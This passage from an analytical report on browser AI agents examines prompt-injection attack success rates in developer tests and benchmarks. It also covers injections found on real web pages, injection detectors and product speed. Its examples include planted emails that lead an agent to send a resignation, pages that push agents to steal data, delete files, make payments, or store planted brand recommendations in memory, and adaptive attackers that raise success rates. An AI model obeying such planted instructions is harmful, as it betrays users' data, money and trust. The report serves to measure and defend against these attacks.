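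| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Human red-teamers' attacks, 129 scenarios, 10 tries each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Human red-teamers' attacks, 129 scenarios, 10 tries each | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Human red-teamers' attacks, 110 scenarios, 10 tries each | 2.09% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Human red-teamers' attacks, 110 scenarios, 10 tries each | 2.64% | 0% |

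The unit counted in the August 2025 figures is slightly unclear. 23.6% is 29 of 123 cases, but 11.2% doesn't match any whole number of cases, since 13 would be 10.6% and 14 would be 11.4%. Anthropic may have run each case more than once or used a slightly different set of cases.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines injection techniques known to work. With the browser extension's new safeguards, Opus 4.5 followed 1.4% of the attacks it encountered. The older Claude Sonnet 4 followed 10.7% with the original safeguards and 2.0% with the new ones, so most of the improvement came from better safeguards rather than the new model. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that scan incoming content for injections and steer the model when they find one.

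In 2026, Anthropic reported how often attacks written by professional red-teamers succeeded. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gave a success rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 listed the same rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards but only 0.08% with them, which is one success in about 1,290 attempts. The safeguards had presumably improved, since the rate without them had not changed.

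The safeguards in the July test are called auto mode. Probes inspect web pages and other incoming material for injected instructions, and a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

### Why the figures don't form a trend

The raw rates in the first four rows are 23.6%, 8.0%, 31.5% and 3.70%. The human red-teamers' attacks may have been much stronger than the automated ones, so these rates don't show that Opus 4.8 was four times as easy to hijack as Opus 4.5. For the same reason, the fall from 1.4% to 0.5% with safeguards doesn't measure how much safer the product became.

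Comparisons within one test are more reliable. On the 129 scenarios, the raw rate fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for Opus 5. But newer models were not always more resistant. Claude Mythos Preview had a rate of 5.9% in May, while its successor, Mythos 5, had 29.7% in July. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in July, at 0.93%.

A model's rate can also change because the test changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Opus 5 a raw rate of 2.09% instead of 3.70%. Anthropic had cut the test to 110 scenarios and started counting fallbacks, in which a filter for dangerous requests passes the work to an older model.

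According to the September document, the attacks came from tests against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on newer ones. VentureBeat had written in the spring that the attacker adapted in real time, and in July Anthropic called its browser test adaptive. The 129 scenarios probably used the same attacks. If so, the attackers had adapted to Opus 4.7 but not to Opus 5 or auto mode. This might help explain why Opus 4.8, the direct successor of Opus 4.7, did so badly.

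Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes it as more resistant to injection. But Anthropic found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so the improvement does not extend to every kind of manipulation.

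Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). PromptArmor measured a 10.0% attack success rate for this model, but on office assignments, so the figure can't be compared with the browser results to show that Fable had become less resistant since September.

### How successes cluster in a few scenarios

Opus 5's raw rate of 3.70% corresponds to about 48 successes in some 1,290 attempts. All of them came from 11 of the 129 scenarios, a per-scenario rate of 8.5%. The model was therefore secure against these attacks in most scenarios but weak in a few, where more than four in ten attempts succeeded on average. If every attempt had carried the same independent 3.70% risk, ten attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 40 scenarios.

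At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 scenarios (63%), which is twice the attacks' success rate per attempt.

The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 can't be converted in this way. Anthropic reports about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each result in that test, so 1.4% would be 31 to 45 successes. These could all have come from one weak scenario while the others were secure, or they could have been spread so widely across scenarios that a patient attacker would eventually have succeeded in almost all of them.

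Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported on tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, so its result for one kind of work was a poor predictor of its result for the other.

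### What zero successes in 129 scenarios can show

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the July result under a headline that went further than the evidence. As with the zero in 140 runs in Saban's experiment, a small risk could remain undetected. Because successes cluster, the scenario is the better unit here, and zero in 129 gives an upper limit of about 2.8% of scenarios:

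1 − 0.025^(1/129) = 0.028

This limit applies to scenarios and attacks like the ones tested, not to an attacker who can study auto mode and look for ways around it. A coding test in the September system card shows how much difference a better attacker can make. Gray Swan built an automated attacker called Shade, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 tries in each of the same 40 scenarios. The table shows the results for Opus 5 with thinking on.

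| Attacker | Attempts that succeeded | With probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade | 2.68% | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

With the same model and scenarios, the stronger attacker succeeded over 30 times as often without probes and over 40 times as often with them. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect the limits of the attacker. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test because it trained on the test scenarios, and real attackers rarely know their target so well. The attacker also targeted coding agents that lacked auto mode's second check, so its success doesn't show that auto mode would fail in a browser.

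Which results apply to a user also depends on the safeguards they have. Anthropic ran its browser test in Claude Cowork, a desktop product that always uses probes. The "no safeguards" results therefore don't apply to Cowork users, and the zero result applies only with auto mode on. The risk with probes alone is somewhere between the two. In the July computer-use test, probes alone lowered the attack success rate against Opus 5 only slightly, from 0.54% to 0.25% with thinking on. VentureBeat adds that companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's model get none of these product safeguards by default.

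### How far the later results answer Willison

In August 2025, the Chrome extension's attack success rate with safeguards was 11.2% when the agent acted without asking, a mode Anthropic did not recommend. By default, users had to grant access to websites and confirm high-risk actions. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also considered it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the risks.

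The later results largely address the complaint about the size of the rate. At an attack success rate of 11.2%, a user whose agent encountered ten independent attacks would have about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. At 1.4%, the chance would be about 13%, which is still high for an agent with access to someone's email. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk". The results with auto mode are far better, but they can't be compared precisely with those from 2025 because the test changed.

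Red-team tests can't meet Willison's demand for complete reliability, because no number of failed attacks can prove that every future attack will fail. Someone willing to tolerate some successful attacks would ask for less, but would need to know how much damage each one could do. Anthropic's headline rates don't show this, because they count harmful actions of different severity together.

Auto mode partly addresses the objection about users, because a program makes many of the decisions that the first extension left to them. But the published browser results don't include the share of legitimate actions that auto mode blocks. If it often blocks harmless work, users may switch it off, and the rate of zero would no longer apply to them.

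### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan built the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Indirect" means the attack is in material the agent reads, not in the user's request. Participants in a public competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios, with goals such as stealing data, deleting it or making an unwanted payment. The final test used 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models.

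The scenarios cover coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen. The benchmark has no separate browser category, so it is only indirect evidence about browser agents. Its advantage is that it tests models from several companies against the same attacks.

Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within one, ten and fifteen tries. For Opus 5, the rate is 0.2% for one try and 2.0% for fifteen. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifteen would be

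1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 = 0.0296, or about 3.0%.

Rounding explains part of the difference. A published rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25% before rounding, which would give 2.2% to 3.7% over fifteen tries. The reported 2.0% is still just below that range, so the tries were probably not equally likely to succeed.

If all the successes came from one of the 28 scenarios, and each try there worked 5.6% of the time, the average success rate per try over all 28 would be 0.2%. With fifteen tries per scenario, the chance of at least one success would be about 58% in that scenario and zero in the others, for an average of 2.1%. This is close to the reported figure, though other uneven patterns could also produce it. Extra tries help an attacker less when most scenarios are secure, because tries in those scenarios fail however often they are repeated.

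Rounding matters much less at higher rates, and the gap is larger there.

| Model | One try | Fifteen tries, if independent | Fifteen tries, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

In an earlier Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the tries had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%, so the gap grew with the number of tries. The risk of repeated attacks therefore can't be calculated from a single-try rate alone, and developers should publish success rates for both single and repeated tries.

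Anthropic's models did best in the July comparison. The most resistant model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% over fifteen tries, and GPT-5.6 Luna had a rate of 43.9%. The set-up did not obviously favour Claude, because Gray Swan ran the Claude models without extra safeguards against injection, while the others ran through public services that might have included some. The choice of models can still distort the ranking, because a model tends to do worse if competition participants attacked it directly and tailored their attacks to it. Anthropic therefore warned in July that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable, and in September it left out all models that the competitions had targeted.

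By September, the benchmark had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's attack success rate over fifteen tries rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, but the new version used new attacks and also counted fallbacks, so the rise doesn't mean the model had become weaker. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved operating a computer through its screen, as many browser agents do.

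### What other developers publish

In a December 2025 post, OpenAI described its red-teaming of Atlas and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve prompt injection. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to search for attacks on the browser agent. This model could try an attack in a simulation, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the attack. In one example, the user wanted an automatic out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation instead.

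OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks it had found and released the new version to Atlas users. It reported that the automated attacker had discovered strategies that its human red-teamers had missed. Anthropic had written a month earlier that people consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. Both companies use both methods, and neither supported its claim with a direct comparison. OpenAI's account is good evidence that the method finds real weaknesses, but it gives little indication of how many remained, because OpenAI did not publish how far the update lowered the attack success rate.

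In April 2026, VentureBeat found one published injection result for GPT-5.5. It covered connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness against known attacks, compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, GPT-5.5 failed 3.7% of the time. Opus 5's raw rate in the browser test was also 3.7%, but the two tests used different attacks and tasks, so the match doesn't show that the models are equally resistant.

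Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but, according to VentureBeat, published no attack success rate. Parker writes that Google's security team tests Chrome's agent with an automated system that generates malicious websites in an isolated environment, and that outsiders can earn up to $20,000 for breaking through the agent's security boundaries. Parker says the team uses attack success rates to judge changes to the defences, but does not report the rates.

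Meta reported that two protective programs together lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, from 17.6% to 1.75%. The benchmark did not test a finished browser product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no published safety evaluation for Perplexity's Comet.

These differences make the published results misleading for buyers. Of the four large developers that VentureBeat compared, Anthropic published the highest attack success rates that spring, but it was also the only one that published results for a browser. A company that publishes no rate may have a safer agent or a much less safe one. If buyers avoid developers that report high rates but overlook it when others report none, developers have a reason to publish less.

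### What inside access adds, and what it can't settle

The fallback results best show the value of inside access. Fable 5.1 has a filter that detects possible cyberattack requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. In the September browser test, the filter sent 11% of attempts to Opus 4.8, and these produced 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About one in six attempts handled by Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with fewer than one in a hundred handled by Fable 5.1. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had therefore made injection easier. An outside tester who saw only the hijacked browser would probably have blamed Fable 5.1, but training that model further would not have solved the problem.

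Anthropic had access to the system, so it could trace each successful attack to the model responsible and check how much harm the attack would have caused. It rated all the successful browser attacks as low severity and is working on how its filters interact. OpenAI's attacker had a similar advantage because it could see reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders.

Even with inside access, developers can make mistakes that outsiders can't easily find without the test data. Gray Swan discovered that some runs for earlier system cards were labeled "without thinking" but had thinking on. In July, Anthropic listed a rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 without thinking in the computer-use test. In September, with the correct setting and with fallbacks, the rate was 3.57%. The error affected the coding and computer-use tests that Gray Swan's attacker ran, but not the browser results.

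Anthropic has a good reason to keep the scenarios private, because a model trained on them could recognise the attacks. But readers then have to trust Anthropic's choice of scenarios and its definition of success. Outside partners reduce this problem but don't remove it. Gray Swan runs part of the testing, and for Opus 4.8, Anthropic also held a week-long contest that rewarded people who hijacked the live model. The contest for Opus 5 was still being set up when Anthropic published that model's results.

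In August, the month after Anthropic published the Opus 5 results, Zenity Labs demonstrated its attacks on Claude in Chrome. The attacks may have used an older model or a weaker mode, so they don't contradict Anthropic's result of zero in 129. But they show why a developer's own test can't replace attacks by people who choose their own target and method.

These tests also cannot measure a user's overall risk. Anthropic selected scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack, so its rates apply to agents that have already encountered a skilled attacker's work. The risk in ordinary use also depends on how often agents encounter such attacks.

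## Attacks observed on the open web

The risk on the open web depends on how many pages contain injections, what they are meant to do and whether agents follow them. In 2026, academic researchers and several companies published the results of searches for injections that other people had planted.

### Counting injections on public pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then removed false matches, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, often checking similar matches as a group. This left 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

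They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected machines. Those searches looked only for the suspicious phrases, so they add examples but don't help estimate how common injections are. The table covers all 15,387 injections, some of which had more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Make it return random numbers |
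| Protect data | 4,093 | Forbid the reuse of personal details or copyrighted text |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | Make them include a telltale phrase in a form |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Make it write a story |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Promote a product or force a positive review |
| Obtain hidden information | 13 | Reveal the AI system's instructions or secrets |

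Most of these injections seem to come from website owners who don't want programs to copy their content. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6% of them, and only 1.8% were in comments or other user contributions. Among the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, in late 2024, about two thirds already contained an injection at that time, before most browser agents existed.

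Many of the injections would never reach a browser agent. More than half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. An agent that works from screenshots would also miss the many injections hidden in a page's code.

Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections, using phrase matching, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. It published the results on 23 April 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. Google found pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and others were meant to make the agent delete the user's files. Most of the malicious ones, however, looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google saw few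 signs of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many pages it contained.

### Injections that ask for money

Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, found more dangerous examples in data from the company's security products. Four of the 12 cases it describes were attempts to make an agent buy a subscription, make a donation, buy a pair of running shoes or transfer $5,000. The text on the running-shoe page refers to a test, so that case may have been an experiment.

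Another page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. It contained 24 hidden injections meant to make an automated advertisement checker approve the page. Unit 42 calls this the first reported case of its kind but knows of no confirmed success against a checker in use.

Of the attacks Unit 42 detected, 28.6% were intended only to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of detections. The most common delivery method was plain visible text, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found only 236 visible injections among 15,387. Unit 42's detections come from a security company's data rather than a general archive, which may explain part of the difference. Visible text matters more for browser agents because it also appears in screenshots.

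Forcepoint, another security company, verified ten injections on live sites, including some aimed at financial fraud or stealing access keys (*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*). Both companies sell security products and choose which cases to publish. Their examples prove that people have planted such instructions, but are weak evidence of how common the most harmful ones are.

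### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest commercial use of these methods is advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

The links were often behind a button offering an AI summary. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If a hotel chain did this, the assistant might favour that chain when the user asked for a room months later. Website owners can add such buttons with free software, which its promoters present as a way to get more recommendations from AI systems.

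Unlike the injection in the hotel review, this instruction reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a defence that separates the user's words from page content wouldn't stop it. The links target an assistant's memory, not a browser agent's ability to click and pay. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred.

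### BrowseSafe and injections that an agent encountered

Public archives leave out emails, private documents and most social media, where a browser agent may spend much of its time. Perplexity has better access to this material because it can examine the pages that Comet reads.

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Perplexity and Purdue University, describes a benchmark of 14,719 generated examples, some with an injection and some without. It contains no real attacks, but the team used 100,000 anonymised outputs from a browser agent to design realistic web pages. They also trained a detector, also called BrowseSafe, to recognise the pages with injections.

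The researchers added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, to both kinds of page. More than 20 detection models averaged about 90% accuracy on pages without these distractions but about 81% on pages with three of them, evidently because the models relied partly on superficial signs.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a larger benchmark made mostly from real attacks. The researchers, from Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers University, started with 1.15 million suspicious pages that a deployed browser agent, presumably Comet, had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models each voted twice on every page, and a page needed four of the six votes to count as an attack. After the voting and the removal of duplicates, 58,036 pages remained, and further quality checks reduced them to 32,187.

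The team kept each injection unchanged but had an AI model replace names, addresses and other private details on the page around it. The team also added 6,488 examples from the first BrowseSafe, for a total of 38,675.

These attacks look much more hostile than those in the public archive. Of the 38,675 examples, 6,887 were attempts to take data and 16,707 were attempts to cause an unauthorised action. At least 399 of the attempts to take data were real, since only 6,488 of all the examples were older, invented ones. Khodayari and colleagues found 13. About 22% of the injections were in shared documents and 9% were in emails or other messages, which a public crawler would mostly miss.

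The real attacks may still include tests by security researchers, since the selection method can't distinguish criminals' pages from researchers' pages. Chen and colleagues don't report how many pages the agent read in total, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often users encounter attacks.

### Why matched pages matter

Suppose most of the attacked pages in a training set are forums and most of the clean ones are news articles. A detector could score well by flagging every forum, without learning anything about injections. In ordinary use, it would raise false alarms on harmless forums and miss attacks in news articles.

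BrowseSafe++ prevents this by pairing each attacked page with a copy that lacks only the injection. Both pages have the same topic, layout and harmless instructions, such as button labels, so the detector can't use these features to tell the pages apart.

Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train two small detectors, together called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots. Each detector learns to classify single pages, as it must in use, but training also penalises it if the attacked page doesn't score clearly higher than its clean copy. This extra penalty is

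λ × ln(1 + e^(m − d)),

where d is the attacked page's score minus the clean page's score, m is the gap the researchers want, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is close to zero when d is much larger than m, and it grows as the two scores move together or change places.

The table compares the detectors on web pages supplied as HTML code. The detection rates for BrowseSafe++ are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, which is possible because exactly half of the test pages contain an attack. The false-alarm rate for the first benchmark is calculated from figures on the dataset's page, *BrowseSafe-Bench* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025).

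| Test | Detector | Attacks detected | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | BrowseSafe | 84.1% | about 2% |
| BrowseSafe++ | BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| BrowseSafe++ | GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| BrowseSafe++ | GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 21.0% |
| BrowseSafe++ | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |

The first two rows come from different test pages, so they don't show how much better the new detector is. The older detector did much worse on SOPGuard's test pages, and BrowseSafe-Guard might also do worse on attacks from another source. It does somewhat worse on other views of the same pages. From screenshots, it detects about 93% of attacks and wrongly flags 6.1% of clean pages.

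The way Perplexity collected the attacks may also make them easier to detect. Language models, including GPT-5.5, identified which pages were attacks, so injections too subtle for most of them to detect never entered the test. Perplexity supplied the data and helped build both the test and the winning detector, which makes outside checks more important.

If one ordinary web page in 124,000 contains an injection, as in the Common Crawl data, a false-alarm rate of 1.4% means BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 1,700 false alarms for every real attack. The true ratio is probably lower, because the clean test pages are copies of pages that attracted attacks and may look more suspicious than most. Even so, a browser that interrupted the user at every alarm would mostly interrupt harmless work.

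### Do agents obey these injections?

Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the injections they found to 13 language models, in four page formats, and asked for a summary of each page. None of the models was operating a browser. They followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text did so 8% of the time, while proprietary models did so in only five of 800 runs. Plain text was riskier because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. The overall rate was low partly because about a quarter of the runs with the full server response ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

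Chen and colleagues came closer to real use by giving agents a task in an isolated environment with tools, files and invented private data. They tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, starting with the original injection. If it failed, a program revised it based on what the agent had done and tried again, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table shows, for four of the models, the share of tasks in which an attack succeeded.

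| Model | Original injection | After revision | After revision, attacks that change data or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The revisions must have helped the attacks on GPT-5.5, because more attempts alone can't explain the rise. An attack that works 0.49% of the time would succeed within 64 independent tries on at most about 27% of tasks (1 − 0.9951^64). For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, well above the actual result, so repetition could explain the whole increase.

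The original injections best reflect what the agents had been encountering, and they rarely worked. The revised ones show what a persistent attacker with the same goals could do, though a real attacker would need a private copy of the agent to get such detailed feedback.

Recognising an attack did not always protect a model. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in a separate test. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages. That figure counts any response that a language model judged to have followed the injection, whereas the 2.05% for Sonnet 5 in the table counts only cases where the attacker's goal was met. As in WASP, agents started many more attacks than they finished.

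### Real losses and missing evidence

None of these studies identifies a user who lost data or money because someone hijacked their browser agent. The studies count planted instructions or replay them in tests. The thefts by Brave, LayerX and other security researchers were demonstrations. The class action over Comet concerns a setting for access to browsing history, not an attack by an outsider.

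A successful attack could easily go unrecorded. An agent can leak an email while correctly changing a hotel booking, so the user has no reason to investigate. If the user later finds an unfamiliar payment, the website will have recorded it as coming from their own account, and they may blame a stolen password. An attacker can also show the injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including researchers' crawlers.

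The companies that could most easily find victims have reasons not to publish what they know. Perplexity could examine what its agent did after reading each of the 32,187 pages, but Chen and colleagues report only how other models behaved in later tests. A developer that disclosed a successful attack on its own product would risk lawsuits and lost customers. Privacy is also a legitimate reason to withhold details of a user's session.

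Attackers may also have had little to gain so far. Google argues that they weigh costs against benefits, and that earlier AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably even after an attack had misled them. The potential gain also depends on how many people use browser agents. Suppose a malicious page gets 10,000 visits, ten of them from agents, and its injection works 4% of the time. The attacker can expect less than one victim, and an ordinary scam aimed at the other 9,990 visitors would probably pay better. If agents made 1,000 of the visits, the page would produce about 40 victims at the same success rate.

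## Speed, crashes and the withdrawal of early products

The number of people who use browser agents depends on whether the agents are secure, whether they save time, and whether the browser runs without crashing. Speed can mean how quickly the browser loads and runs web pages or how long the agent takes to finish a task, and a browser can be excellent at one and poor at the other.

### Browser speed and agent speed

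Ordinary browsers are fast and differ little in speed. Google's *A Double Victory for Web Speed* reports that Chrome scored 61 on Speedometer 3.1, which measures how quickly web applications respond, and 469 on JetStream 3, which measures how fast a browser runs demanding code. MacRumors' *Chrome Sets Browser Speed Records on M5 MacBook Pro* (2026) reports that the computer was an M5 MacBook Pro with macOS 26.0.1. In tests reported by the security site CyberInsider, a page's main content appeared after about 2.4 seconds in Brave and Chrome and about 2.5 seconds in Edge and Firefox.

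Browser agents are slow, mostly because of the time the model takes to reply. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a security paper on browser agents, reports that a single reply typically takes 5 to 15 seconds. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a safeguard that restricts what agents can do on a website, reports a test in which a program with no model carried out 11 navigation steps on GitLab. This took 13.93 seconds on average over 30 trials. If a model had chosen each step, its replies would have added 55 to 165 seconds, or 80% to 92% of the new total. Displaying each page a tenth of a second sooner would have saved about one second.

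Web pages can cause more of the delay in research tasks. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) measured a system that gathers answers from many live websites. Fetching and processing a page took a median of about six seconds, sometimes much longer, and accounted for up to 53.7% of the running time. Some of that delay comes from the websites and the network, so a faster browser would remove only part of it.

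### How long reviewers waited

The most useful timings of released products come from Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?*. Reporter Nicholas De Leon gave three tasks to Atlas, Comet and Edge's Copilot Mode, apparently in late 2025.

| Task | Atlas | Comet | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a restaurant table | about 90 seconds | nearly 3 minutes | stuck for over 2 minutes, then over 2 minutes on a second try |
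| Compare two laptops | 2 minutes 5 seconds | about 2 minutes, then about 90 seconds on a second try | 6.5 minutes |
| Summarise five emails | about 2.5 minutes | about 40 seconds | about 1 minute |

Each timing comes from a single attempt, and De Leon doesn't specify the browser versions or the computer used. The differences between products are therefore weak evidence, especially since Comet's time on the laptop task fell by a quarter on the second try.

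The email times are easier to explain. Atlas opened each message in the browser and took screenshots, while Comet asked for a direct connection to the Gmail account. An agent can be much faster when it doesn't have to click through a website. Safeguards also took time. During the laptop task, Edge asked for permission to visit Samsung's website. De Leon admired the caution but thought the interruption defeated the purpose of the agent.

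De Leon thought that booking the table in a phone app was just as easy and arguably faster, but that Atlas compared the laptops faster than he could have. These are impressions, since he gives no time for doing either task by hand. The user's own time matters as well as the total time. If writing the request takes 20 seconds and checking the result takes 30, an agent saves effort on a two-minute task even if it works for five minutes in the background, as long as the user doesn't have to watch it or keep answering its questions.

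A test by DreamHost, a web-hosting company, ranked the same products differently. In *We Tested 5 New AI Web Browsers*, Glassman describes asking each browser to find five coffee makers with grinders for under $100 on Amazon, put them in a table and add two to the cart. Comet succeeded and stopped before the purchase. Atlas also completed the task, but it hovered over the search bar for about five seconds, then spent another ten analysing the page, which Glassman considered too slow to be usable. Dia and Chrome could not operate the site at the time. Glassman says the team timed each task but doesn't publish the total times, the browser versions, the machine used or the number of tries.

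Other reviewers had similar complaints. Bloomberg's *AI Browsers Aren’t Smart Enough Yet to Take Over the Internet* (2025) describes occasional bugs and failures on seemingly simple requests during a month with Atlas and Comet. Whitwam's Ars Technica review, *We let Chrome's Auto Browse agent surf the web for us* (2026), found that Google's agent sometimes paused for long periods to choose a move in an online game, and that it stopped early and needed more prompting. For Claude in Chrome, the best timing available is still Willison's measurement of one minute and 45 seconds for a single successful search.

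Competitors also publish comparisons. Strawberry, which sells its own agentic browser, scored its product 99.2 out of 100 on 12 tasks, Comet 90.8 and Atlas 73.3. Its browser finished the tasks in 43 minutes, or about three and a half minutes each. But Strawberry based the tasks on what its own users do every day, which probably favoured its product.

All of these tests are at least several months old, and most date from 2025. Artificial Analysis estimates that the fastest models now need 1.5 minutes for an office task, so the tests probably overstate how long a current agent would take.

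### Crashes and memory use

No systematic study appears to have measured how often agentic browsers crash. Such a study would run a specified version on a specified computer for many hours, count the crashes and hangs, and repeat the same browsing in Chrome without an agent. The available evidence is developers' lists of bug fixes, reviewers' remarks, and memory tests of ordinary browsers.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes list 16 numbered versions between 28 October 2025 and 10 March 2026, and mention crash fixes for three of them. The table shows the main stability and performance fixes.

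| Date | Problem that OpenAI worked on |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | All tabs going blank |
| 18 December 2025 | Tabs occasionally getting lost; high memory use ("possible fix") |
| 15 January 2026 | Excessive memory use; a possible crash when moving tabs to a new window |
| 21 January 2026 | Crashes, with no details |
| 11 February 2026 | Crashes when opening incognito windows |
| 18 February 2026 | High processor use in the background; poor performance in long sessions |

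The list shows that Atlas had these faults, and the two memory repairs within a month suggest that the first did not fully work. It doesn't show how many users had crashes or how often. A company that describes its repairs openly can also look worse than one that writes only "bug fixes", which is all OpenAI wrote for several other versions.

Most of these faults are unrelated to the agent. For example, a browser can crash when someone opens an incognito window, even if they aren't using AI. The agent also had a problem that OpenAI called "laziness", which meant it gave up too easily on tedious work such as going through hundreds of emails. OpenAI reported on 24 February that it had made the agent more persistent.

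Among the reviewers, Glassman had the most trouble with Dia, which crashed frequently with several tabs open and often froze on heavy web applications. De Leon saw Edge's agent get stuck in one of four attempts. This shows that the problem exists, but four attempts are too few to estimate how often it occurs (95% confidence interval: about 1% to 81%).

Memory tests also don't yet show how much memory an agent uses. Martin (2026), in *Is Chrome Still the Best Browser in 2026?*, compared Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Arc on one machine and found that Chrome used the most memory and processor time when idle. Measuring the agent's share would require running the same browser with the agent on and off. *ceLLMate* reports a similar test of its safeguard, a Chrome extension, which used about 25 megabytes. That is a small amount for a modern computer, but the safeguard doesn't include an agent.

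### Decodo's ranking of 45 agents

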